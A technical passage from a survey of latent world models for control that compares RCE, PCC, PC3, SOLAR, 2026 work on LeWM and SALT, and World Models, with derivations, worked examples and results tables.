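$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t) = \iint p(z_t \mid x_t)\; p(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid z_t, u_t)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid \hat{z}_{t+1})\; dz_t\, d\hat{z}_{t+1}$$

The encoder maps the current image to a random latent state, the transition model moves this state forward, and the decoder maps the result to the next image. Everything the model uses to predict the next image must therefore pass through $\hat{z}_{t+1}$, which has two or three dimensions in the smaller tasks. This makes the latent state a natural candidate for planning. The random bottleneck between input and output comes from *Bottleneck Conditional Density Estimation* (2016), a framework for learning the distribution of one high-dimensional quantity given another.

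As in E2C, the transition is linear with coefficients from a network, but the network no longer computes them at the state to which they apply:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = A_t z_t + B_t u_t + o_t, \qquad (A_t, B_t, o_t)\ \text{computed at a random point}\ \bar{z}_t \sim p(\bar{z}_t \mid x_t)$$

RCE treats the linearization point $\bar{z}_t$ as another random variable to infer. In practice $\bar{z}_t$ is close to $z_t$ but not equal to it, so the coefficients must also predict correctly for a nearby state. This favours the tangent coefficients, which iLQR needs, over coefficients that are correct only at a single point. As with the random sampling in E2C, the effect weakens if training makes the sampling distributions very narrow.

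The transition has no noise term, so $z_t$, $\bar{z}_t$ and the action determine $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. The randomness of the real system therefore has to appear in the spread of $p(z_t \mid x_t)$. In the example of the agent on a line, with $A_t = 1$, the encoder would learn a spread of about 1 for the current position, even though the image shows it to within 0.1. This is an odd description of the physics, because it turns uncertainty about the future into uncertainty about the present, but it gives the right distribution for the next image. This approach suits noise of constant size, but noise that grows with the torque would be harder to express because the encoder does not receive the action.

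Karl and colleagues instead include an explicit noise vector $w_t$ in their transition model at every step. During training, a recognition network infers $w_t$ from incoming data, working forwards in time. The transition is deterministic once $w_t$ is known. Their locally linear version adds a term $C_t w_t$ to $A_t z_t + B_t u_t$, which keeps the disturbance separate from the state.

### Inferring the state backwards

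Training needs plausible values for the hidden variables behind each recorded transition, and RCE finds them in reverse order. One encoder maps the next image to a distribution $q(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})$, and training draws $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ from it. A second encoder takes this draw and the current image and proposes a linearization point from $q(\bar{z}_t \mid \hat{z}_{t+1}, x_t)$. The transition network computes its coefficients there, and the current latent state then follows by solving the linear equation:

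$$z_t = M_t\,(\hat{z}_{t+1} - B_t u_t - o_t), \qquad M_t = A_t^{-1}$$

RCE needs no third encoder to infer $z_t$, because the forward transition is deterministic and exactly one $z_t$ leads to the given $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. Suppose the agent on the line starts from an image that encodes around 0 and tries to move by 0.5, and the next image encodes at 2. With $M_t = B_t = 1$ and no offset, the inferred starting state is 1.5. If the encoder's spread for the current image is 1, this state is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which is unremarkable. If the spread is 0.1, it is fifteen standard deviations away, and training will widen the spread until such outcomes become plausible. Backward inference is used only in training, because the next image is available only in recorded data. During control, the agent encodes the current image and plans forwards.

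Solving the equation requires $A_t$ to have an inverse. The network avoids the problem by producing the inverse itself, in the form

$$M_t = I + v_t r_t^\top, \qquad v_t \ge 0,\quad r_t \ge 0$$

where no entry of either vector is negative. As in E2C, the determinant is $1 + v_t^\top r_t$. Since the dot product of two non-negative vectors cannot be negative, the determinant is at least 1, and a matrix with a non-zero determinant always has an inverse. In E2C, which has no sign constraint, $v_t = (1, 0)$ and $r_t = (-1, 0)$ would give a matrix that erases the first coordinate, so that no calculation could recover it. The forward matrix is cheap to compute as well:

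$$A_t = I - \frac{v_t r_t^\top}{1 + v_t^\top r_t}$$

For example, if $v_t = (1, 2)$ and $r_t = (0.5, 1)$, the dot product is 2.5 and the determinant is 3.5. Multiplying $M_t$ by the $A_t$ from this formula gives the identity.

The constraint limits how well $A_t$ can describe an upright pendulum. Multiplying $v_t$ by $A_t$ shrinks it by the factor $1/(1 + v_t^\top r_t)$, and $A_t$ leaves any vector perpendicular to $r_t$ unchanged, so no eigenvalue of $A_t$ exceeds 1. Without torque, however, a small lean of an upright pendulum grows by roughly the same factor at every step, which requires an eigenvalue above 1. If the latent state represents the pendulum faithfully, $A_t$ therefore cannot be the true Jacobian at that point. The model can still predict well there, since the offset $o_t$ also varies with the linearization point, but iLQR then works with a matrix that understates the instability.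 RCE nevertheless balanced the pendulum in most runs, presumably because the agent replans after every action and so keeps correcting the error.

### The four terms of the bound

With these pieces, Banijamali and colleagues maximise a lower bound on $\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$ for every transition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_t = {} & \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_{t+1} \mid \hat{z}_{t+1})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\bar{z}_t \mid \hat{z}_{t+1}, x_t)\,\|\,p(\bar{z}_t \mid x_t)\big)\big] \\
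& + H\big(q(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z_t \mid x_t)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The expectations run over draws from the two encoders, and $z_t$ is the state that the backward equation returns.

The reconstruction term, $\log p(x_{t+1} \mid \hat{z}_{t+1})$, measures how well the decoder reproduces the next image. Unlike E2C, RCE decodes a latent state inferred from the next image itself, so noise in the dynamics does not blur the target.

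The KL term penalizes the linearization point more the further it moves from what the current image alone would suggest. The model needs this penalty because the second encoder uses the next image to compute the point during training, and the agent will not have that image when it plans.

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For one latent entry, it rises from about $-0.88$ at a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.73 at 0.5. Rewarding entropy stops the encoder from shrinking each image's latent distribution to a single point, which the fixed prior helps prevent in an ordinary VAE.

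The dynamics model learns mainly from the last term, $\log p(z_t \mid x_t)$. This term is high when the encoder assigns high probability, given the current image, to the state traced back from the next image. Wrong dynamics matrices produce a $z_t$ with low probability, which lowers the term.

The proof of the bound sets the contribution of the deterministic links to zero, but changing variables from $z_t$ to $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ rescales the probability density by the determinant of $M_t$, which adds a term $\log(1 + v_t^\top r_t)$. The sign constraint keeps this term nonnegative, so the published expression is still a valid lower bound, though looser than it could be.

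With that term included, the entropy and the last term combine into a single KL divergence between the encoding of the actual next image and the model's prediction of it. E2C's latent KL term compares the same kind of distributions in the opposite order, which matters under noise. In the example of the agent on a line, the encodings have a standard deviation of 0.1 and scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1. E2C's KL is lowest when the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1, which ignores the noise, and even then it averages 50 per transition. RCE's KL is lowest, at about 2.3, when the prediction has a standard deviation just above 1, which is correct. E2C's encoder can reduce its KL from 50 to 2 by widening the encodings' standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5, but the latent state then contains much less information about the agent's position.

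This ties training to planning only if the network that encodes the next image during training also encodes the current image when the model is used. Levine and colleagues argue that RCE lacks a proper counterpart to E2C's latent KL term.

The published procedure for optimising the bound starts with weights above 1 on the two middle terms, the KL penalty and the entropy, and gradually reduces both weights to 1. Levine and colleagues found this procedure sensitive to the schedule and prone to convergence problems, and trained their own copies of RCE on the unweighted bound.

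### Success rates as noise grows

Banijamali and colleagues compared RCE with E2C on the four tasks from the E2C paper: the plane with obstacles, the pendulum, the cart-pole and the three-link arm. They tested both methods without noise, then with increasing Gaussian noise added to the simulated state, and reported results over 20 runs at each level. Without noise, the two methods performed similarly, and E2C's success rates on the plane and the pendulum were already high, which left little room for improvement. Both methods got worse as the noise grew, but E2C's performance fell much faster.

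| Task | Noise level | RCE success | E2C success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 5 | 85% | 45% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 70% | 40% |

The conditioning gap predicts this pattern, and E2C's success rate drops sharply, from 100% to 45% on the plane and from 90% to 40% on the pendulum. But each rate comes from only 20 runs. On the plane, 85% and 45% mean 17 and 9 successes, and if the methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. On the pendulum, the counts are 14 and 8, and the chance is 11%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If some runs share a trained model, they are not independent, and a misleading gap is more likely.

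RCE also differs from E2C in its objective, random linearization points, backward inference and constrained matrix, and the overall success rates don't show which of these helped. Backward inference is the most likely candidate because RCE's advantage appears when noise is added, but the reversed KL divergence would produce the same pattern.

Banijamali and colleagues trained and tuned both RCE and E2C themselves, on tasks that Watter and colleagues had chosen to demonstrate E2C. The noise was also the kind that suits RCE best, because it was Gaussian and independent from step to step, much like the Gaussian spread that RCE's encoder learns. A gust of wind that lasts for several steps, or a joint that sticks, would break the Markov property. When Levine and colleagues later trained both methods ten times per task, again with Gaussian noise, RCE had no consistent lead over E2C.

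## Shaping the latent space for linear planners: PCC, PC3 and SOLAR

E2C and RCE build linearity into the transition model, but neither paper shows that the best plan in the latent space is also a good plan in the real system. Levine and colleagues worked out how much planning in the latent space can increase the control cost, and they turned each source of the increase into a term of the training loss. Their method, PCC, is named after its three loss terms, prediction, consistency and curvature.

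### From the real system to the latent plan

When an agent has to choose $T$ actions in advance, the best choice minimises the expected cost in the real system, where the next image follows an unknown distribution $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$. An agent that plans in a latent space solves a different problem, which Levine and colleagues derive from the first in three changes.

PCC first replaces the true image dynamics $P$ with a learned distribution $\hat P$, which encodes the image, applies the transition model and decodes the result. Planning with $\hat P$ would require generating an image and encoding it again at every step, so PCC next encodes only the first image and then applies the transition model repeatedly to its own output. Finally, it plans with iLQR, which replaces the transition model with linear approximations around a trial trajectory. Each of these changes can make the chosen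 actions worse.

For the first two changes, the extra cost in the real system is at most

$$L(U_{\mathrm{lat}}) - L(U^*) \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\bar U}\;T^2 c_{\max}\sqrt{3R_{\mathrm{pred}} + 2R_{\mathrm{cons}}}$$

where $L(U)$ is the expected total cost of an action sequence $U$ in the real system, $U^*$ is the best sequence and $U_{\mathrm{lat}}$ is the best one according to the latent model. The largest cost of a single step is $c_{\max}$, and $\bar U$ is the size of the range of possible actions. The two remaining quantities are averages over the training data:

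$$R_{\mathrm{pred}} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\,\|\,\hat P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\big)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_{t+1} \mid x_{t+1})\,\|\,\hat P(\hat z_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\big)$$

Prediction, $R_{\mathrm{pred}}$, measures how far the model's distribution over next images is from the real one. Consistency, $R_{\mathrm{cons}}$, compares the encoding of the actual next image with the latent state that the transition model predicts. It serves the same purpose as E2C's latent KL term, but with the two distributions in the order that suits noisy dynamics. Prediction error appears in the bound once because $\hat P$ replaces $P$. It appears twice more because the derivation requires encodings of images that the model generates, and Levine and colleagues substitute encodings of real images, which they can compute from the data.

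The factor $T^2$ appears because a mismatch at one step can change the cost of every later step. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probabilities of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence.

The bound is far too loose to give a useful guarantee for a trained model. The cost of a 40-step plan is at most about $40\,c_{\max}$. If $\bar U$ is 1, the bound drops below that worst case only when the sum under the root is less than 0.00004. Even with perfect image prediction, this would require the means of the predicted and encoded latent distributions to be within one percent of a standard deviation of each other. The derivation also assumes that the training data cover all states and actions. Levine and colleagues sampled both uniformly in simulators, which is not possible with a physical robot. The derivation further assumes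 that the latent cost is the cost of the decoded image, but the experiments use the squared distance to the encoded goal, as E2C and RCE do. The theory is therefore best read as a reason to choose these loss terms, and the experiments have to show whether they work.

The loss that PCC minimises is a weighted sum:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm p}\,\big(-\mathbb{E}\log \hat P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm c}\,R_{\mathrm{cons}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{cur}}\,R_{\mathrm{curv}}$$

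The first term differs from $R_{\mathrm{pred}}$ only by a constant. Levine and colleagues tune the weights by hand instead of taking them from the bound. *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control* (Shu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) lists them as 1, 8 and 8 on every task.

Neither of the first two terms can be computed exactly, so PCC bounds both with an inference network that works backwards from the next image, as RCE does. The bound on the prediction term has one part for image reconstruction and three for the latent states, and the bound on the consistency term consists of the same three latent parts. PCC weights the prediction term by 1 and the consistency term by 8, so the latent parts have a total weight of 9 and the reconstruction part has a weight of 1.

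### Curvature and a planner that never settles

PCC's transition model is an ordinary non-linear network, $f^{\mathrm{lat}}(z, u)$, with Gaussian noise added to its output. iLQR obtains $A_t$ and $B_t$ by differentiating it, so the matrices are true slopes, which E2C's $A_t$ need not be. A true slope can still be a poor guide a short distance away. PCC therefore penalises the error of the linear approximation at random nearby points:

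$$R_{\mathrm{curv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f^{\mathrm{lat}}(z + \epsilon_z, u + \epsilon_u) - f^{\mathrm{lat}}(z,u) - \big(\nabla_z f^{\mathrm{lat}}\,\epsilon_z + \nabla_u f^{\mathrm{lat}}\,\epsilon_u\big)\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_u$ are Gaussian with standard deviation $\delta$. The penalty is zero if the transition is linear.

The one-step problem from the description of iLQR shows what the penalty is meant to prevent. The state is again 1, the goal is 0 and the cost is $(z')^2 + 0.1u^2$, but the rule is now $z' = z + 0.5u + 0.5u^2$. Around $u = 0$, the linear approximation is $z + 0.5u$, so iLQR picks $u = -1.43$ and predicts a cost of 0.29. The state actually lands at 1.31, farther from the goal than before, and the cost is 1.91. Doing nothing would have given a cost of 1. At $u = -1.43$ the slope is $-0.93$, so the next pass reverses direction and picks $-0.02$. Later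 passes end up alternating between about $-0.2$ and $-1.55$, and iLQR never finds the best action, $-0.45$, which has a cost of 0.79. Practical planners often add a line search, which shortens any correction that raises the cost. That would stop the jumping but require many small steps.

For this rule, the linear approximation has an error of $0.5\epsilon_u^2$, which gives a penalty of $0.75\delta^4$. The penalty would be 25 times smaller with a coefficient of 0.1 on $u^2$, for which iLQR did converge.

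The penalty depends strongly on $\delta$. In the example it is 0.75 at $\delta = 1$ but only 0.000075 at $\delta = 0.1$, even though iLQR's first step had a length of 1.43. Levine and colleagues explain that a very large $\delta$ requires the transition to be linear everywhere, which most systems do not allow. A small $\delta$ makes the penalty easy to satisfy, but their guarantee then holds only if the trial trajectory is already within about $\delta$ of the best one, which nobody can check without knowing the best trajectory. Shu and colleagues list $\delta = 0.01$ for PCC, which corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.1. Unless the latent units are small, this smooths the transition only very close to each point.

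Differentiating through the Jacobians is slow when the latent state is large, so Levine and colleagues also tried an amortised version. In it, two extra networks learn the matrices $A$ and $B$ that best fit the transition around each point.

### PCC against E2C and RCE

The comparison covers TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and the four tasks from the E2C paper. The table lists the percentage of time steps spent at the goal under noise-free dynamics, first averaged over the ten models that Levine and colleagues trained for each method and task, then for the best model.

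| Task | RCE, average | E2C, average | PCC, average | RCE, best | E2C, best | PCC, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 2.1 | 5.5 | 35.7 | 9.2 | 36.5 | 72.1 |
| Pendulum | 24.7 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 68.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Cart-pole | 59.5 | 7.3 | 54.3 | 99.5 | 40.2 | 93.9 |
| Three-link arm | 1.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 20.9 | 47.2 |
| TORCS | 27.4 | 28.2 | 60.7 | 39.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 |

PCC has the highest average on every task except the cart-pole, where RCE is slightly ahead. On the pendulum, the best E2C model is as good as the best PCC model, but more of PCC's training runs produce a usable model. On the plane, PCC also trained 64% faster than RCE and about as fast as E2C.

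Levine and colleagues then removed the terms one at a time. The last column is the amortised version.

| Task | Full PCC | No consistency | No curvature | Amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 35.7 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Pendulum | 58.7 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| Cart-pole | 54.3 | 5.1 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Three-link arm | 18.8 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 11.5 |

Removing the curvature term lowered the score on all four tasks, by varying amounts. On the cart-pole, the score fell by 37 points, with standard errors of about 4 and 2 points on the two scores. On the plane it fell by 6, with standard errors of about 3.5 on each score, so chance could explain the difference. The plane's true dynamics are linear away from the borders, so an encoder that preserves them doesn't need the penalty. Surprisingly, the score fell by only 8 points on the pendulum, even though no single linear model fits its whole swing.

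The full version scored almost four times as high as the amortised one on cart-pole, although Levine and colleagues call it only slightly better. Amortising cut training time by just 6% to 15%.

### PC3: training without a decoder

PCC still needs a decoder, which is discarded after training. Shu and colleagues argue that predicting images is hard, uses many parameters and may force the latent state to represent details that do not matter for control. Their method, PC3, keeps the consistency and curvature terms but replaces image prediction with predictive coding, which trains the encoder to keep information that links one time step to the next.

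The argument uses mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Shu and colleagues consider predictors of the next image that can compare it with the current one only through their encodings. They prove that the best such predictor falls short of the true dynamics by a KL divergence of at most

$$I(X_{t+1};\, X_t, U_t) - I\big(E(X_{t+1});\, E(X_t), U_t\big)$$

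where $E$ is the encoder and the capital letters stand for random images and actions from the data. The encoder has no influence on the first quantity, so training only has to maximise the second. No decoder appears in it.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so PC3 maximises a contrastive lower bound. A batch contains $K$ recorded transitions. For each next state $z_{t+1}$, the loss rewards the transition model $F$ for giving it a higher probability from its true predecessor than from the others in the batch, which act as decoys:

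$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln \frac{F\big(z_{t+1}^{(i)} \mid z_t^{(i)}, u_t^{(i)}\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} F\big(z_{t+1}^{(i)} \mid z_t^{(j)}, u_t^{(j)}\big)}$$

An encoder that maps every image to the same point cannot separate the true predecessor from decoys, so this objective counteracts collapse.

The contrastive loss does not make the transition model accurate, however, because it depends only on the ratio between the next state's likelihood given its true predecessor and its likelihood given a decoy. Suppose the data contain two transitions, one in which the state stays at 1 and one in which it stays at $-1$, and that the model predicts $\eta$ for the first and $-\eta$ for the second with a standard deviation of 1. The correct value is $\eta = 1$, which makes the state 1 about 7.4 times more likely from its true predecessor than from the decoy. At $\eta = 10$ the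 prediction is badly wrong, but the loss is lower, because the decoy's prediction is even farther off and the ratio rises to about 500 million.

PC3 therefore also trains the transition model to give the actual next encoding a high probability. This objective alone would again encourage collapse, since tightly packed encodings are easy to predict. Shu and colleagues add Gaussian noise of fixed size to the next encoding, which caps the probability that any model can reach. The contrastive term then has to spread the states out to keep them distinguishable despite the noise.

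They tested each ingredient on two pendulum tasks, one starting near the top and one requiring a swing-up. The size of the latent map is the average squared length of a latent vector, and the last two columns give the percentage of time at the goal.

| Version | Size of latent map | Curvature loss | Balance | Swing-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PC3 | 16.2 | 0.03 | 99.1 | 58.4 |
| No consistency | 101.5 | 0.0025 | 31.1 | 7.5 |
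| No noise | 0.04 | 0.0009 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
| No curvature | 66.1 | 0.56 | 96.9 | 21.7 |

PC3's latent map expands without the consistency term and collapses without the noise. Both ablated versions have a lower curvature loss than full PC3 but control the pendulum much worse, because low curvature doesn't help when the transition model is wrong or the encodings are indistinguishable.

The last row is the best evidence in either paper that curvature matters to iLQR. Removing the penalty barely affected balancing, where the arm stays in a small region, but cut the score by almost two thirds on swing-up, which passes through most of the pendulum's states. Part of the penalty's effect may come from shrinking the map, since a smaller map also reduces the errors due to actions. But the curvature loss fell about 19-fold while the map shrank only fourfold, so the transition probably became closer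 to linear as well.

Shu and colleagues also compared PC3 with PCC and with SOLAR, an earlier method that learns while it controls.

| Task | PC3, average | PCC, average | SOLAR, average | PC3, best | PCC, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 74.4 | 56.6 | 68.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Pendulum, balance | 99.1 | 91.9 | 67.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum, swing-up | 58.4 | 26.4 | 35.4 | 84.0 | 66.9 |
| Cart-pole | 96.3 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
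| Three-link arm | 42.4 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 45.8 |

The best PC3 and PCC models tie on three of the five tasks, but PC3's average model comes closer to the best one than PCC's does. On the other two, the swing-up and the three-link arm, PC3's best models are also better than PCC's. PC3 trained 1.85 times as fast as PCC.

PCC's average score on the plane rose from 35.7 in its original evaluation to 56.6 in the PC3 paper, while its average on the pendulum swing-up fell from 58.7 to 26.4. Shu and colleagues shortened the control runs on every task except the plane because SOLAR needed so much computation. A shorter run leaves less time at the goal after a swing-up, which could explain the lower pendulum score. It cannot explain the higher plane score, so implementation details must change these scores by about as much as some of the differences between methods. SOLAR also ran with default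 settings and only one model per control problem, so its scores are a weak test of the method.

### SOLAR: small steps on fresh data

E2C, RCE, PCC and PC3 all learn one model of the whole system and then plan through it. In *SOLAR*, Zhang, Vikram and colleagues (2019) question whether a planner needs such a model. If a linear approximation holds only locally, an agent can fit one to recent experience, improve its behaviour slightly, collect new data and fit another. Each linear model has to be good enough to find a direction that improves the actions, but it never has to predict correctly far from its data.

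The limit on each change is a constraint. Let $\bar p(\tau)$ be the distribution of trajectories $\tau$ under the current policy and $p(\tau)$ the distribution after the update. The new policy minimises the expected cost in the fitted model subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\tau)\,\|\,\bar p(\tau)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The agent enforces this by changing the cost to $\frac{1}{\lambda}C(s_t,a_t) - \log \bar\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, which penalizes actions that the old policy $\bar\pi$ would rarely have chosen. The old policy is linear with Gaussian noise, so the extra term is quadratic and the usual backward pass still solves the problem exactly.

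Such a limit would have helped in the curved example. If the action could change by at most 0.3 per update, the first step would be $u = -0.3$ instead of $-1.43$, the state would land at 0.895, and the cost would fall from 1 to 0.81, close to the best possible 0.79.

SOLAR still needs a latent space in which linear models fit well. Its VAE-like training assumes that latent states follow linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and that costs are quadratic in those states, and it adjusts the encoder to reduce the errors of both assumptions. The dynamics matrix is random, so it can differ between trajectories. Training yields a probability distribution over plausible matrices, which SOLAR combines with the latest data to fit a local dynamics model for each time step. Shu and colleagues describe SOLAR's latent model as globally linear, which is true of the pretraining stage but not of the controller,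 whose matrices change from step to step. SOLAR estimates the current state with a Kalman filter, which combines the whole history of images and actions and can therefore recover velocity even though each image is a single frame.

The agent first collects many random trajectories to train the encoder and the prior, then repeatedly fits local models, updates the policy and collects more data. Retraining the encoder during this loop didn't improve the final results, so the encoder effectively stays fixed and only the local dynamics keep changing.

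Zhang, Vikram and colleagues compared SOLAR with PPO, a method that learns a policy directly from rewards without a model. On a simulated car that had to reach a target, SOLAR learned within about 1,500 episodes, while PPO needed over 25 times as many. On a two-joint arm, PPO needed about 40 times as many. PPO eventually performed better on both tasks. They also ran RCE with its original code and tuned it extensively, but it learned none of the simulated tasks. It did reach the goal on the plane once they fixed the goal's position, as in the original RCE experiments. Moving the goal between episodes is a modest change, so this failure suggests that RCE's published success rates depended on a narrow setting.

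Unlike the other methods here, SOLAR was tested on a physical robot. A Sawyer arm with seven joints stacked Lego blocks using 64 by 64 colour images, without joint angle readings. SOLAR solved each of three versions of the task with about two hours of robot time, counting an average distance of 2 cm or less from the goal as success. Sharing one pretrained encoder across the three halved the total data. In the other task, the arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, and the only reward came from a person pressing a key when the mug ended up there. After about an hour, the mug finished 1.85 cm from the goal on average. With a similar amount of data, deep visual foresight, which plans by predicting video, left it 4.5 cm away. That hour excludes the time the researchers spent collecting 180 images of the mug on the coaster to train SOLAR's cost model.

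A version of SOLAR that used a neural network to plan a few steps ahead learned the two easier stacking tasks faster than SOLAR itself. In the hardest task, where the block started on the table, it kept reducing the distance between the blocks but never lifted the block to place it on top. It could not plan farther ahead because its predictions deteriorated quickly. SOLAR's local approach avoids long predictions, but it usually learns one policy for one starting position and one goal. PCC and PC3 can reuse a trained model for any goal image in the same environment.

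### What 2026 studies measured

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether simpler latent transitions help planning in current models. Both use LeWM, the decoder-free, single-frame model that lacked velocity information in the tests described earlier, and both plan with CEM. CEM never linearises the model, so PCC's argument about iLQR does not directly apply.

Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, also call their penalty a curvature penalty, but it measures how much the latent path bends. It equals $1 - \cos(v_t, v_{t+1})$, where $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ is the move from one latent state to the next, so it is zero when the path is straight. A perfectly linear transition can still produce a bent path. For example, a small swing of a pendulum traces an ellipse in the plane of angle and velocity, although its dynamics are almost exactly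 linear. This penalty would straighten that path, while PCC's would be close to zero.

They trained three models for each of ten penalty weights above zero, plus a baseline without the penalty, on four tasks. The table gives the success rates for some of the weights. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a passage. Reacher uses a two-joint arm, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

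| Penalty weight | TwoRoom | PushT | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 94.7% | 82.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.005 | 90.7% | 93.3% | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| 0.1 | 96.7% | 54.7% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 20.7% | 84.3% | 87.3% |

A penalty weight of 0.1 worked best in TwoRoom and Cube but ruined performance in PushT. Zhu and colleagues trace this to how strongly the predicted outcome responds to actions. A stronger penalty brings the predicted futures of different action sequences closer together, but it usually shrinks the differences that affect the distance to the goal less than the others. This helps the planner up to a point. In PushT, even the goal-relevant differences shrank so much that the planner could probably no longer tell good sequences from bad ones. An iLQR planner would face a related problem, since actions hardly change the predicted next state when $B_t$ is tiny.

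Zhu and colleagues tested how far these transitions are from linear by fitting a single affine map, a matrix plus an offset, to each trained model. The map explained between 12.7% and 63.1% of the variation in the predicted moves. They then scaled the part of the response to actions that the map did not capture, without retraining the models. Removing this part entirely lowered the average success rate in all nine settings. Editing a trained model this way is a harsher test than training a linear one from the start, because the encoder cannot adapt.

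A model trained with such a constraint does exist. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, introduced SALT, in which the next latent state is an affine function of the current one for any given action:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}(u_t)\,z_t + \mathcal{B}(u_t)$$

E2C's matrices depend on the state and its prediction is linear in the action, while SALT's matrices depend on the action and its prediction is linear in the state. SALT's linearity also has a different purpose, which concerns how errors accumulate. When a model predicts from its own predictions, an early error passes through all later transitions. In SALT, each transition only multiplies the error by $\mathcal{A}(u_t)$, whatever the state. In a non-linear model, the effect also depends on the state and includes terms that grow with the square of the error. Zhang, Du and colleagues prove that a transition's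 slope is independent of the state only if the transition is affine in the state.

SALT's single-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of LeWM, but its average success rate over the same four tasks was 92.7%, compared with 82.7% for LeWM. Most of the gain came from Cube, where the success rate rose from 67.3% to 94.0%, while on PushT it rose only from 87.3% to 88.0%. On PushT, measured error amplification grew 4.3-fold over twenty steps in SALT and 8.7-fold in LeWM. The E2C experiments also found that better prediction did not bring better control, since the non-linear variant predicted the next image better but controlled the pendulum worse.

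SALT's gains come only partly from its affine structure. SALT also trains on five-step rollouts, where each prediction feeds the next, while LeWM trains on single steps. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained both models both ways and obtained the following averages.

| Training | LeWM | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Five-step rollouts | 77.8% | 92.7% |

With single-step training, the structure made a difference of 1.7 points, which is too small to interpret when each figure comes from one trained model per task. Rollout training helped the affine model and hurt the non-linear one. The best interpretation is that a simple transition makes training on long rollouts effective, which is a different benefit from the one PCC's theory describes.

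The two studies support the low-curvature argument only indirectly, because neither used iLQR or measured the error of the linear approximation that PCC penalises. The direct evidence remains the ablations of PCC and PC3. Both studies also show a limit to how much simplicity helps. On Reacher, Zhang, Du and colleagues forced SALT to use one matrix $\mathcal{A}$ for every action, so that only the offset could vary, and success fell from 90.7% to 11.3%, about the same as random actions (12%). Zhu and colleagues' single affine map also explained the least variation on Reacher, about 13%. The globally linear variant of E2C similarly failed on the pendulum.

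## Recurrent prediction and a small controller: World Models

E2C, RCE, PCC and PC3 shape the latent space so that a planner can work in it, but Ha and Schmidhuber's World Models uses no planner. Its agent for a car-racing game has three parts: a VAE that compresses each frame, a recurrent network that predicts the next compressed frame, and a linear controller that chooses the action. The VAE and recurrent network have 4.77 million parameters in total, and the controller has 867.

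### Compressing frames and predicting the next code

The VAE takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, or 12,288 numbers. Four convolutional layers encode it as a latent state $z_t$ with 32 entries. Training took a single pass over the frames from 10,000 episodes in which a car drove at random.

The second part of the agent is its memory, an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and what it forgets. Its hidden state $h_t$ has 256 entries, and after each action $a_t$ it updates them:

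$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{LSTM}(a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

An output layer then turns $h_{t+1}$ into a probability distribution for the next latent state, $z_{t+1}$. The LSTM trained for 20 passes over the same random episodes as the VAE. At every step it received the encoding of the recorded frame instead of its own last prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber stored the VAE's mean and standard deviation for each frame and sampled a new $z_t$ for every training batch, to keep the network from overfitting to a particular sample.

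Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two networks separately because they found it more practical. In the conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they add that the recurrent network needs no images, so it can train on whole episodes of 1,000 frames at once.

### Events that happen or do not

The network predicts a mixture of Gaussians because some events either happen or don't. Ha and Schmidhuber give the example of a monster in the game VizDoom that may or may not shoot a fireball. VizDoom was their second experiment, in which the controller trained inside the model. Suppose one latent entry will be near 4 if the monster shoots, which happens one time in ten, and near 0 otherwise. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. About 29% of its draws fall between 1 and 3, where the entry never lies, and hardly any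 fall near 4. A mixture of two Gaussians, one at 0 with a weight of 0.9 and one at 4 with a weight of 0.1, describes both outcomes.

The car-racing model uses five Gaussians:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{32} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_{i,k}\; \mathcal{N}\big(z_{t+1,i};\, \mu_{i,k}, \sigma_{i,k}^2\big)$$

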